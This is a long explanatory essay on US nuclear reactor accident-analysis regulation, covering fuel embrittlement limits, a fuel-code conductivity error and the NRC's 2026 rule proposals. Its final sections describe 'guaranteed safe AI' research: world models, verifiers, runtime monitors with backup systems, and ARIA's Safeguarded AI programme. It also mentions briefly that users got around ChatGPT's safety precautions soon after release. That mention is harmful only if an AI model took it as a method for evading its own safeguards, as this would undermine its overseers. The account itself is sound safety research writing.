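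For that question, the NRC used a ranking table, the tool CSAU had introduced. *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables on High Burnup Fuel Fragmentation, Relocation, Dispersal* (Palazov, Bolger and colleagues, 2024) covers design basis accidents in both common types of reactor. Its eight authors included specialists from Oak Ridge, two universities and the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, as well as a retired member of the Halden project. They assessed each phenomenon's importance, the state of knowledge about it and the related uncertainty. The original CSAU table ranked only importance, but the new tables also show which important processes are poorly understood. The NRC used them when writing draft guidance on dispersal, though they include only phenomena the experts could name.

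Neither Appendix K nor the realistic methods accounted for fuel escaping from the cladding. The five acceptance criteria did not mention it either, and a calculation could satisfy the temperature and oxidation limits while tubes burst and lost their fuel. The pessimistic assumptions in Appendix K gave some indirect protection, since tubes that are cooler than calculated burst less often. But the highest cladding temperature is a poor measure of danger once part of the fuel has left the cladding. The 2026 proposal would reduce the problem mainly by treating the largest breaks as beyond the design basis.

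### Limits that no longer fitted the cladding

From 1997 the NRC ran a research programme on how heavily used cladding behaves in an accident. Argonne did much of the testing, alongside jointly funded work at Halden and at the Kurchatov Institute in Russia. The results cast doubt on the limits themselves.

Hydrogen causes much of the trouble. In normal operation, the zirconium slowly corrodes in the water and absorbs some of the hydrogen this releases. In an accident, this hydrogen speeds up the embrittlement that oxygen causes, so an old tube can turn brittle after less oxidation than a new one.

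After long use, fuel pellets bond to the cladding, and oxygen from the bond can also diffuse into the metal, even if the cladding never bursts. The 17% limit does not count this oxygen.

The third mechanism, breakaway oxidation, depends on time. The oxide that forms at high temperature is dense and protects the metal underneath, but after long enough in hot steam it changes crystal structure and cracks. Oxidation then accelerates, and the metal absorbs a great deal of hydrogen and quickly becomes brittle. This eventually happens to all zirconium alloys, but how soon depends on their composition and even their surface roughness.

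The NRC concluded that limits of 2,200°F and 17% oxidation together may not always keep the cladding ductile after the water returns. It kept 2,200°F as the upper temperature limit, though some cladding might need a lower one. The planned change to the oxidation limit was larger. Paul Clifford, a fuel specialist on the NRC staff, told the agency's advisers in 2013 that the limit would fall from 17% or 18% to 6% as burnup rose.

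Suppose an analysis gives a 95/95 value of 10% for the oxidation of an old rod whose cladding can withstand only 6%. The statistical statement may be correct, and the plant passes, but the result does not show that the cladding will survive. An Appendix K result of 10% would not show this either. Because the prescribed calculation is pessimistic, the real oxidation might be well below 10%, and possibly below 6%, but nobody could tell from the licensing document.

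The NRC staff found protection of this kind in a preliminary assessment of operating reactors. They concluded that the reactors had enough margin, given how cladding had performed in tests, the power that old rods realistically produce, and the conservatisms in the existing analyses. They saw no need for immediate action. The hidden margin helped to keep the plants safe under a doubtful limit, but the NRC needed a separate investigation to establish that.

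The revised limits would still be proxies for what the regulator cares about. The NRC acknowledges that there is no credible analysis of the forces on tubes in a core damaged by such an accident, so nobody can say how much strength is enough. It prefers to require ductility instead, because even slightly ductile cladding resists fracture well, while brittle cladding might shatter. For the burst part of a tube, it accepts that ductility may be lost, because tests indicated that the limits set for the rest of the rod would be sufficient there too.

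Turning the findings into law has taken longer than the research. The proposed replacement rule, 10 CFR 50.46c, covered all three mechanisms and the burst region (Federal Register, 2014). It would also have applied to any light-water reactor fuel, whereas the existing rule names particular cladding alloys. The staff sent a final draft to the Commission in March 2016, and the Commission returned it on 11 April 2024 (Federal Register, 2025). The Commission told the staff to find a risk-based treatment, to consider the matter together with fuel dispersal and large breaks, and to ask whether a temperature limit belongs in the regulation or only in guidance.

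In the meantime, NRC staff have used annual safety assessments to confirm that plants remain safe. The assessments would continue for owners who keep the old rule, because the 2026 proposal includes the embrittlement findings only in a voluntary alternative. The NRC expects to need little or no further regulation if most owners adopt the alternative. For more than 25 years after the research began, plants could therefore comply with limits that the regulator had come to doubt, and their safety depended partly on a yearly check separate from those limits.

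### Fuel that conducts less heat with age

Radiation damage and the buildup of fission products make a fuel pellet conduct heat less well, an effect called thermal conductivity degradation. As a result, the pellet stores more heat. Both CSAU and BEMUSE had ranked pellet conductivity among the most influential inputs.

For a pellet with uniform heating and constant conductivity k, the average temperature exceeds the surface temperature by q/(8πk), where q is the power per metre of rod. At 20 kilowatts per metre, a conductivity of 3 watts per metre per kelvin gives a difference of 265 K. If the conductivity falls to 2, the difference grows to 398 K, and the pellet's average temperature is 133 K (239°F) higher when the pipe breaks.

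Many fuel codes did not reduce thermal conductivity as burnup rose. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2013), the transcript of a meeting between staff and the agency's outside advisers, explains that the measurements were inconclusive when the NRC approved those codes. Before 1990, the public Halden temperature data went no higher than a burnup of about 40, and conclusive data arrived during the 1990s. Appendix K had called for conductivity to depend on burnup since 1974, before anyone could reliably quantify the effect.

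Developers had compared the codes with data from old fuel, but the comparisons did not expose the omission. The data mostly concerned fission gas, which leaks out of the pellets and raises the pressure in the rod. Laboratories can measure the gas by puncturing a used rod. Hotter fuel releases more of it, because the gas diffuses faster through the grains of the pellet, but the diffusion rate itself is hard to measure. A code that underestimated the temperature of old fuel also underestimated the gas release, so developers raised the diffusion rate until the calculated release matched the data. The higher rate compensated for the error in temperature, so the code calculated the right pressure but still too little stored heat.

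The NRC's own fuel code, FRAPCON, needed more than one correction. The 1997 version used measurements on fresh pellets that researchers had doped with imitation fission products. Tests on pellets that had really been in a reactor showed a larger loss of conductivity, and a 2003 version included it. In simplified form, the newer model is

k = 1 / (A + B·T + terms that grow with burnup) + electronic term

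where T is the temperature and A and B are constants. The fraction describes heat carried by vibrations of the crystal, and it dominates below about 2,000 K. Burnup enlarges its denominator. The developers also had to refit four or five settings in the gas model, because they had tuned them to temperatures that were too low. The code now predicts the Halden temperatures with a standard deviation of about 5%.

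The NRC alerted the industry to the degradation in October 2009. In December 2011, Westinghouse reported an analysis of one plant in which the effect could raise the peak cladding temperature by more than 100°F (56 K). A second NRC information notice, dated 13 December, dealt specifically with realistic models of emergency cooling.

On 17 February 2012 the NRC announced that it had written to eleven plants that used Westinghouse's realistic models and had reported peak temperatures above 2,000°F. Correcting the error could bring them close to the 2,200°F limit or over it. They had until 19 March to reply, and the staff would recommend restrictions on operation if the replies did not show compliance. Another 23 plants received copies for information. One of them, Watts Bar 1, used one of the same methods but had reported less than 2,000°F, according to an NRC message. The error affected both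 ASTRUM and its predecessor, so replacing response surfaces with random sampling had not removed it.

By February 2013 the staff had received 50 to 60 reports, according to the NRC transcript. The estimated corrections ranged from zero to 200 or 300°F (110 to 170 K). Some calculations were still conservative without any correction, and others needed a penalty. A correction of 200°F would put a plant that had reported a 95/95 temperature of 2,050°F over the limit.

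An Appendix K calculation could have the same error if it took its starting temperatures from such a fuel code. But it would still include the prescribed pessimistic assumptions, and analysts had found roughly 700°F of margin in five of them, more than twice the largest correction reported. The figures come from different plants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the old method would usually have covered the omission.

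### How far hidden margin covers the unknown

An unmodelled process affects the two invented plants from earlier sections differently. In one, a pessimistic calculation gives 2,150°F for an accident that would really reach 1,700°F. If a process that nobody has modelled adds 200°F, the accident reaches 1,900°F, which is still below the calculated figure. In the other, a realistic code gives a mean of 1,500°F with a standard deviation of 150°F, so 95% of outcomes should stay below 1,747°F. If the unmodelled process adds 100°F to every outcome, only 84% stay below that temperature. If it adds 200°F, only 62% do, though the calculated share is still 95%.

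The quantified band covers only the uncertainties that somebody listed, while the margin in a pessimistic calculation can also cover errors that nobody listed. This is the best argument for keeping some unexplained pessimism in a safety case, and the conductivity episode supports it. A realistic analysis can still leave room for surprises between its upper value and the legal limit. The plant in the CSAU demonstration had 628°F of room, enough to absorb the largest correction. The eleven plants had less than 200°F, so they were exposed to an error that a plant with a wide margin could have ignored.

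This protection depends on luck, however, because the unknown effect has to act on the quantity that the calculation exaggerates and be smaller than the exaggeration. The surplus heat assumed under Appendix K could cover extra heat from fuel that had slid into a swollen tube, but it could not show whether powder in the coolant would block the core.

Regulators can also count the same margin more than once. They relied on Appendix K's conservatism to offset the Dougall-Rohsenow formula, then to offset the movement of crumbled fuel, and they counted analytical conservatisms again when the embrittlement results came in. Each judgement was defensible, but they relied partly on the same margin. Owners have to keep a running total of known code errors, but there is no such total for the effects that hidden margin is supposed to cover, and nobody could produce a reliable one without knowing the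 real temperature.

Margin can also weaken the incentive to investigate. Because the margin in Appendix K covered the effects of fuel movement, the NRC saw no reason for a major review of existing analyses. Thin margins at particular plants did expose the conductivity error, but only after many years. One adviser at the 2013 meeting estimated that people had known about the effect for 10 or 15 years.

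### Checking old approvals against new data

Clifford told the advisers that the root cause was the continued use of old codes well beyond the range of their data. He said one could argue that the NRC should not have allowed a burnup of 62 when it had data only up to 40. Revoking an approval is difficult because plants' operating licences refer to the codes and owners use them at every refuelling.

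The staff had therefore attached a condition to its approval of PRIME, a newer fuel code from General Electric's fuel business. The condition requires the company to identify new data every five years and show that they do not change the code's predictions or uncertainties. The staff was considering similar conditions for other codes, as well as approvals with an expiry date, which an international review of the NRC had recommended.

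The advisers were divided. Sam Armijo feared the staff would receive many trivial results, and Graham Wallis worried companies would investigate less if every discovery created more work. William Shack thought a letter was a modest demand that put the responsibility where it belonged. Michael Corradini pointed out that a notice solves only part of the problem, because the NRC must then review a corrected model and owners must adopt it. Westinghouse's corrected code was not expected to win approval before 2015. Several owners had promised new analyses for 2015 to 2017 but could change those dates.

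A five-yearly check would probably have caught the conductivity error in the 1990s, because the Halden measurements directly contradicted the codes. It would have helped less with embrittlement, because the fault was in the regulator's own limit and not in any company's model.

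## How far realism should go: rule proposals from 2005 to 2026

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to go further towards realism than it had in 1988. For the largest pipe breaks, the proposal would let plant owners calculate the expected course of the accident without accounting for uncertainty. Owners could also change their calculation methods without asking the NRC first, if it had approved their programme for testing such methods.

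Both provisions are part of the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal of about 550 pages that combines 17 measures. A May 2025 executive order had required the agency to rewrite its regulations and to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". In the NRC's announcement (2026), its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

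The rule was not yet final in early December 2026. Comments closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group, compiles its *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) from the agency's own schedule, and lists the final rule for 26 February 2027. A different rule, which lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors, was the first major change to the reactor regulations that the NRC finalised under the order, Hale reported on 28 October in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026).

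### A dividing line among pipe breaks

The 1988 rule applies the same criteria to every break, from a small leak to the complete severing of a main pipe, although large breaks are much less likely. The NRC first proposed treating large breaks differently in 2005, and its staff sent the Commission a draft final rule in 2010, but that rule never took effect. Section 50.46a of the 2026 proposal builds on the 2010 draft. It would set a "transition break size" and relax the analysis required for larger breaks.

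To choose this size, the NRC needed to know how often pipes of different sizes break. Operating records were not enough, because the few ruptures in the main cooling circuits of power reactors have involved pipes less than two inches (5 cm) across. The agency therefore used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements where data and models are insufficient. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829), published in final form in March 2008, reports the experts' estimates of how often ageing and damage to the metal would cause breaks of each size in typical plants.

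The NRC started with the break size expected once in 100,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). It based this size on the 95th percentile of the estimated frequencies, near the pessimistic end of the experts' range. It then increased the size to account for uncertainty in the elicitation, causes of breaks the experts had not considered, and pipes that are especially prone to fail.

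| Reactor type | Break size expected once in 100,000 reactor-years | Transition break size |
|---|---|---|
| Pressurised water reactor | 6 to 10 inches (15 to 25 cm) | The largest pipe attached to the main loop, typically 10 to 11 inches (26 to 28 cm) inside |
| Boiling water reactor | 13 to 20 inches (33 to 51 cm) | The larger of the feedwater pipe and the residual heat removal pipe, about 18 to 24 inches (46 to 61 cm) |

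The boundary for pressurised water reactors is based on a difference between the main pipes and the pipes that branch off them. The main pipes are about 30 inches (76 cm) across and have much thicker walls, and the experts judged them much less likely to break.

The NRC reviewed the causes that the elicitation had left out and concluded that none called for a larger transition size. Stuck valves and blown seals are more frequent than broken pipes, but they leave openings well below the transition size. Cranes move most heavy loads during refuelling, when the circuit is no longer under pressure. A rare, very strong earthquake could break a large pipe directly only if the pipe already had a crack about 30% of the way through its wall and 145 degrees around it. An earthquake could also tear pipes by toppling the supports of heavy components, but at the two plants the agency studied, this would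 happen about once in a million years.

It also had to decide whether to assume that water leaves from one end of the broken pipe or from both. The experts had pictured a round hole of a given area, so the proposal counts only one end. This makes the difference between the old and new limiting cases larger than the diameters suggest. A 30-inch pipe open at both ends has an open area of about 1,400 square inches, while an 11-inch pipe open at one end has about 95, roughly one-fifteenth as much.

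### Best estimate without the uncertainty

Owners could choose between section 50.46a and the existing rule. The new section would treat the largest breaks as beyond the design basis, but the plant would still have to be able to cope with all of them, including the complete severing of the largest pipe. The analysis would differ as follows.

| | Breaks up to the transition size | Larger breaks |
|---|---|---|
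| Calculation | Appendix K, or a realistic model that meets the criteria with 95% probability | A realistic model at nominal conditions is enough |
| Failure of safety equipment | The worst single failure | None |
| Power from the grid | Lost | Available |
| Equipment that may count | Safety-grade only | Other equipment too, if operators could supply it with on-site power within about 30 minutes |

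Nominal conditions are the plant's expected operating state, "without biases or uncertainties" in the agency's words. The calculation in the right-hand column is therefore a best estimate with no allowance for uncertainty. This is Option 4 in the IAEA's guidance, and it becomes acceptable only because the proposal moves the largest breaks beyond the design basis.

Leaving out the uncertainty can make a large difference. In the CSAU demonstration, the 95% value for the second reflood peak was 578°F above the mean, and a nominal calculation would not include that difference.

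Suppose a nominal calculation of the largest break at a hypothetical plant gives a cladding temperature of 2,100°F, and the uncertainty in that figure has a standard deviation of 150°F. The chance that the cladding exceeds 2,200°F is then about 25%. The plant would fail under the 1988 rule, which accepts a chance of about 5%, but would pass under the proposal if the limit stayed at 2,200°F.

The rarity of the break would have to provide the protection that the uncertainty band used to give. If such a break happens once in 100,000 years, the invented plant would exceed the limit about once in 400,000 years, and a plant that just meets the 95% standard would exceed it once in 2 million years. Both figures are reassuring, but they depend on the estimated break frequency. If breaks are ten times as common as the experts thought, the invented plant would exceed the limit once in 40,000 years.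 Under Appendix K, by contrast, the cladding should survive the break however often it occurs.

The NRC justifies this by arguing that pessimistic assumptions about a very unlikely accident restrict the plant's design and operation in ways that can make more likely accidents worse. An owner who no longer has to design around the severed main pipe could improve the response to small breaks by changing the number of accumulators, the start times of the diesel generators or the order in which equipment starts. This is a good argument, given how attention to the largest break had displaced attention to small ones before Three Mile Island. But owners could also use the freed margin to raise power. The NRC acknowledges that this could increase the overall risk of a release, and would accept the increase if a risk assessment showed it to be small.

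The agency also expects the relaxed analysis to eliminate most or all of the calculated escape of crumbled fuel from burst tubes. That would solve a licensing problem without changing how the fuel behaves in a real accident.

The 2,200°F limit would move from the regulation to a guide, along with the limits on oxidation and hydrogen. The rule would require only that the fuel stays in a shape that water can cool and that cooling continues for as long as the radioactivity requires. Each fuel design would need its own NRC-approved limits. An applicant with a new kind of cladding could then justify a different temperature limit without asking for an exemption.

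The rest of the package treats rare events more strictly. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's panel of outside experts, summarises DG-1454, a draft guide on sorting accidents by frequency. Events that start at least once in 10,000 reactor-years would belong to the design basis and need the traditional conservative analysis. Events between that frequency and once in a million reactor-years would need a realistic analysis that evaluates the key uncertainties and checks for "cliff edges", where a slightly worse condition leads to a much worse outcome. Owners could generally ignore rarer events.

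Pipe breaks would thus stay in the design basis down to a lower frequency than other events, but below that frequency their analysis could leave out uncertainty. A search for cliff edges would be useful there, because a single nominal run shows only one side of an edge. In the LOFT tests, for example, whether the core quenched early depended on whether the pumps kept running.

### How far the frequency can be checked

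Operating experience alone can't confirm the baseline break frequency of one in 100,000 reactor-years. Suppose that 100 reactors each ran for 50 years without a large break, for a total of 5,000 reactor-years. If the true frequency were λ per reactor-year, the chance of seeing no breaks would be e^(−5,000λ). The record would therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only frequencies above about 3/5,000, or one in 1,700 reactor-years, which is 60 times the baseline. Supporting the baseline with the same confidence would take about 300,000 reactor-years without a break.

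The NRC therefore needed indirect evidence when it rechecked the nearly twenty-year-old estimates. It reported the results in two November 2024 white papers. In one check, it used a computer program called xLPR to calculate how cracks would grow through pipes and how likely the pipes were to rupture over 80 years of operation, for four of the pipe systems in the original study. The original frequencies matched the new results or were higher.

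In another check, analysts counted cracks, leaks and thinned walls and used a model to estimate how often these would lead to large breaks. Such damage is far more common than ruptures and usually precedes them. The estimated frequencies were lower for the period since 2005 than for 1970 to 2004. The agency also questioned its own specialists and two members of the original panel. The two panel members confirmed that the old estimates were conservative for breaks above the transition size, and neither group found a general problem that would undermine those estimates.

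These checks support one another, but they are not fully independent. The xLPR runs mostly kept the original study's assumptions and inputs, and a check by two of that study's own experts is not a hard test of its judgements. The decline in cracks and leaks is the strongest evidence because it comes from plants, not from the earlier study.

The original experts' estimates also assumed that inspectors would keep examining the welds at the traditional rate, for example once every ten years, and nobody knows how much more often pipes would break if inspections became less frequent. Engineers who write the industry's inspection standards are working to reduce the number of inspections. The proposal would therefore require owners who adopt section 50.46a to inspect a sample of the welds in pipes above the transition size, before they start using it and in every later inspection interval.

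The break frequencies are representative of American plants, and an individual plant's could be higher. Some sites have had to revise their earthquake hazard estimates noticeably since the Fukushima accident of 2011. Each owner would have to show, with up-to-date earthquake data, that the transition size applies to the plant, and would have to check again after later changes. Without the second check, an owner could use the low break frequency to justify a change that raises it. The check matters most when the owner raises power, because a hotter circuit, faster flow and more neutrons can all make breaks more likely.

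The standard transition size would not apply to newer designs such as the AP1000, because the experts had not considered them. Their owners would have to propose and justify a size of their own.

### Changing a method without prior approval

Under 10 CFR 50.59, an owner may already make many changes to a plant without asking the NRC. But the owner needs a licence amendment to change any part of a calculation method described in the plant's safety report, unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same". Switching to a different method also requires an amendment, unless the NRC has already approved that method for the same use. When the Commission adopted this wording in 1999, it said it wanted to allow very little freedom where a new method gives less conservative results.

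The limit protects the margin on which the NRC based the licence. Suppose a plant's approved method gives a cladding temperature of 2,000°F, and a planned fuel change would raise this to 2,080°F. A newer method gives 1,950°F for the changed plant. Comparing 1,950°F with 2,000°F would make the change look like an improvement, although it heats the cladding by 80°F. The staff had already ruled out such comparisons in 1997. An owner has to use the same valid method to calculate the temperature before and after a change.

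The NRC now considers the limit an obstacle to better tools. Computers and data have improved greatly since the 1990s, but an owner who wants to replace an old code with a more accurate one may need a licence amendment because the new code is different. The agency sees this as one reason owners keep inferior methods.

Its solution is an optional new section, 50.221, on the credibility of modelling and simulation. An owner would set up a programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ), which would work in this way:

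1. The owner decides which models and simulations the programme covers.
2. The owner writes down a process for showing that a model is credible, meaning that it predicts well enough for its intended use. The depth of the checks has to match the risk that would follow from an error.
3. The NRC reviews and approves the programme for each method of evaluation. It rejected a single general process, because physical phenomena and sources of error differ too much between reactor types.
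4. The owner can then put a new or revised method into use without prior review, once the method has passed the programme's tests.

The NRC would thus judge how owners test their models more than the models themselves. Regulatory Guide 1.203 already describes how to develop and assess a model, but the agency reviews the resulting method. The US Food and Drug Administration issued similar guidance on model credibility in November 2023, and the aviation industry is writing its own standard.

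A draft guide, DG-1468, describes an acceptable programme. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the programme starts by assigning a risk level to each use of a model, based on how much a decision relies on the model and how serious the consequences of a wrong result would be. The committee understands the new freedom to apply to models of low or medium risk. A calculation that puts a plant close to its temperature limit should then still go to the NRC, although this depends largely on who assigns the risk level.

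The conductivity episode supports the proposal in one respect. Owners faced a years-long wait for the NRC to approve a corrected code. With an approved programme in place, they might have adopted a corrected code as soon as it passed its tests.

The same episode also shows how a flawed model can pass. The errors in the old fuel codes offset each other, so the codes would have satisfied any programme that relied on the fission gas data. Only a requirement to compare the codes with temperatures measured in old fuel would have exposed the fault.

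The choice of tests therefore matters more than the quality of the paperwork. In the ATRIUM exercises, teams tended to drop experiments that their codes predicted badly. An owner who wants a lower calculated temperature has a stronger motive to drop such experiments than a research team. The NRC could limit this by approving only programmes that fix the experiments and the pass marks before the owner runs the new model, just as an analyst must fix the number of code runs before sampling.

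The NRC and its advisory committee disagree about who would benefit. The NRC says the new route could be "particularly beneficial" for advanced reactors, whose developers often have little experimental data when they apply for a licence. If these developers had to prove their methods as thoroughly as existing plants do, they would need years of tests first. Under section 50.221 they could update their methods as operating data come in, without a full review each time. The committee thinks the route suits established vendors, who have long experience and plenty of test data, and that developers of advanced reactors may find it hard to use. It asked the staff to broaden the guide.

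The committee's doubt is convincing for a reactor's first years, when there is little data to validate the model against. The NRC's argument is stronger for later years, when the reactor has produced measurements. But the first licence would rest on a poorly tested model and a promise to improve it, so it would need a wide margin, which the proposed section does not itself require.

### Risk figures for changes to the plant

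Another change to the same regulation would let owners use risk figures to show that a plant modification needs no prior approval. The figures come from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the core. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a single change could add at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year (one event in 2 million reactor-years) to the frequency of core damage, and at most a tenth of that to the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity. The total frequency of core damage would have to stay below one in 10,000 reactor-years.

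The owner would also have to show that the plant keeps enough safety margin and enough defence in depth (several independent layers of protection). The committee found little guidance on how to judge what is enough. NRC staff check such judgements when they review licence amendments, but under the proposal the owner would make them alone. The committee recommended that the staff examine these judgements in its first audits of owners who use the new provision.

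These extra conditions matter because a risk model, like a system code, leaves out failures that nobody has listed. The NRC says the figures would supplement the traditional safety analysis, not replace it.

### Support, doubts and the agency's replies

The advisory committee supported the rule "at a high level" and welcomed its reduction of excessive conservatism. It also warned that removing detailed requirements could create new safety vulnerabilities, and that making such broad changes so quickly could leave contradictions in the text. It asked the staff to look for them during the comment period. Its July letter did not assess the transition break size, because the committee had advised on the fuel part of the package in February 2025.

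The committee also questioned DG-1454's claim that a plant complying with the existing regulations automatically has adequate defence in depth. Those regulations grew out of experience with large water-cooled reactors. A reactor with a different coolant may fail in ways they do not cover, so the committee suggested assessing such designs separately.

Nieh described the new routes as optional. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes him as saying that "the name of the game right now is optionality". He said the agency did not want to force new technologies into unsuitable frameworks, and acknowledged that the reforms would be worth little if the new programmes proved hard to use.

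Industry had influenced the text before July. The NRC published the basis for the fuel provisions in September 2023 and received fifteen submissions. Seven came from nuclear companies and trade associations, five from named individuals, two from anonymous writers and one from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had attacked the interim criteria in 1971 and was the only advocacy organisation to respond.

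The reactor supplier Framatome had earlier suggested replacing the detailed cooling criteria with two broad ones, and the NRC adopted most of the idea. It changed one of the two criteria from the temperature of the core to whether the fuel can still be cooled, so an applicant could argue that some escaped fuel is harmless. The agency also acted on concerns that experts raised when it rechecked the break frequencies. It uses the plant-specific evaluations to address earthquakes and changes in the plant, and owners must keep the ability to cope with even the largest break.

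Commenters had 45 days to review the full proposal, which was about 550 pages long, while other proposals were also open for comment. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* describes an "extraordinarily busy summer", with comment periods for eight rules in July and August. This workload made it harder for outsiders to examine the proposal in detail, particularly technical provisions such as the nominal analysis.

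The agency's schedule also listed a rule for 30 September 2026 titled "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". If the rule ends the committee's reviews of such proposals, the NRC will lose an outside check while owners gain more freedom to approve their own work.

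## How AI safety guarantees use a model of the environment

Engineers calculate how reactor accidents would unfold because they cannot stage them. Similarly, developers of autonomous AI systems cannot test a system in every situation where it might do harm. Some researchers therefore want to prove or estimate an AI system's safety using a mathematical model of its environment. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI" in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that safety standards for powerful AI should be at least as high as those for aircraft, medical devices and nuclear power plants.

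They object to testing mainly because it can find failures but can't rule them out. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Test results also hold only while conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, one can be 95% confident that it fails less than about three times per million miles. That may no longer be true if other drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars.

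### Environment model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system in this sense has three components besides the AI itself:

- The environment model, which Dalrymple and colleagues call a world model, describes what may happen after each action the AI could take.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, such as a limit on the yearly probability that a robot injures somebody.
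- The verifier is a procedure that calculates whether the AI meets the specification in the modelled environment. It produces a proof or a numerical bound that other people can check.

The formal definition of the environment model is

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

S is the set of states the world can be in, A the set of actions, and O the set of observations the AI can receive. Δ(O × S) is the set of all probability distributions over the next observation and state, and P(…) stands for any set of such distributions. So for each state and action, the model returns a set of probability distributions. A set with one distribution commits the modeller to definite probabilities. A larger set expresses Knightian uncertainty, where the modeller has no good grounds for choosing one probability over another.

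Under the definition, this model should cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that matter to the specification, and "if feasible" it should conservatively overapproximate them. An overapproximation includes everything that can happen and possibly some things that cannot. It is the counterpart of conservative bounding in reactor licensing, but "if feasible" also allows models that are merely realistic.

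Because nobody can model people both accurately and understandably, Dalrymple and colleagues again suggest a conservative approach, which is to list a set of possible behaviours for each person and require the verifier to check every one. A model of a pedestrian would then have to include the possibility that she steps into the road, but not its probability. They also note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells, which modellers have to infer from data with suitable caution.

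They rank environment models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | Environment model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
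| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

One system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker ones of the people around it.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. The first is that any safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. This is true, although the assumptions can still be wrong. The second is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because a verifier needs to predict every way things could go wrong, which is more than an attacker needs to predict to carry out one plan.

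They also reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 90% for 100 steps, 37% for 1,000 and almost zero for 10,000. Someone also has to determine ε, which is as hard as determining the error D of a reactor code in an accident that has never happened.

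Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor to compare the model's predictions with what happens while the AI is in use, and a trustworthy backup system to take over if they diverge. Operators could also deploy the AI for a limited period and renew the verification before each extension, which keeps n small.

### What happened to the proposal after 2024

Guaranteed safety has since become an accepted research topic. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes it, but notes that environment models with formal guarantees remain challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models as they act. An agent would refine its predictions from experience while building a simplified symbolic version of the model that a verifier could use. The paper cites evidence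 that researchers can already learn models whose simplification error can be measured.

The British government has funded the idea through Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body for ambitious research. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, and Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a layer that verifies its outputs.

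Fast progress in AI changed the plan. In an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised machine learning because he expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary abilities by themselves. ARIA (2026) reported on 30 April that he had handed the programme over to Nora Ammann.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* set out a new plan in May 2026. The plan moves the £18 million intended for machine learning into open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency reviews applications for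 cybersecurity projects in quarterly batches and expects to fund only a few. The menu of ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* still listed the programme's funding as open in early December 2026.

Dalrymple turned to software because of urgency and quick feedback, but the change also makes the environment model much easier to build. For a program, the model consists mainly of the permitted inputs and a list of what an attacker can do. Ammann cites an American defence project in which verified software, including the operating system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems such as a manned helicopter. But even these small models can leave something out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

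The programme still aims to cover harder environments. Its theory projects are meant to produce languages that can "soundly over approximate" many areas of application. Ammann wants these languages to express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, which would accommodate probabilistic estimates as well as pessimistic bounds.

### Bounding every possible disturbance

Engineers who design controllers for vehicles and machines have long had a method of the bounding kind, called reachability analysis. They describe how the state x changes from one step to the next under an action u and a disturbance w, such as wind or a sensor error:

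x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), with w(t) always in a set W

The analyst assumes nothing about how likely each disturbance in W is. The analyst calculates the set R(1) of all states the system could be in one step after the known initial state, then the set R(2) of all states it could reach from there, and so on. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, no sequence of disturbances from W can cause harm, even if an adversary chooses them.

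Reachable sets often grow quickly. Suppose a robot in a corridor drifts sideways by up to 1 cm in each step and never corrects its course. After 100 steps, the reachable set extends 100 cm to either side. If the drifts were independent and evenly spread between −1 and +1 cm, the robot would be within about 11 cm of its course 95% of the time. The reachable set is about nine times wider because it includes the case where all 100 drifts go the same way.

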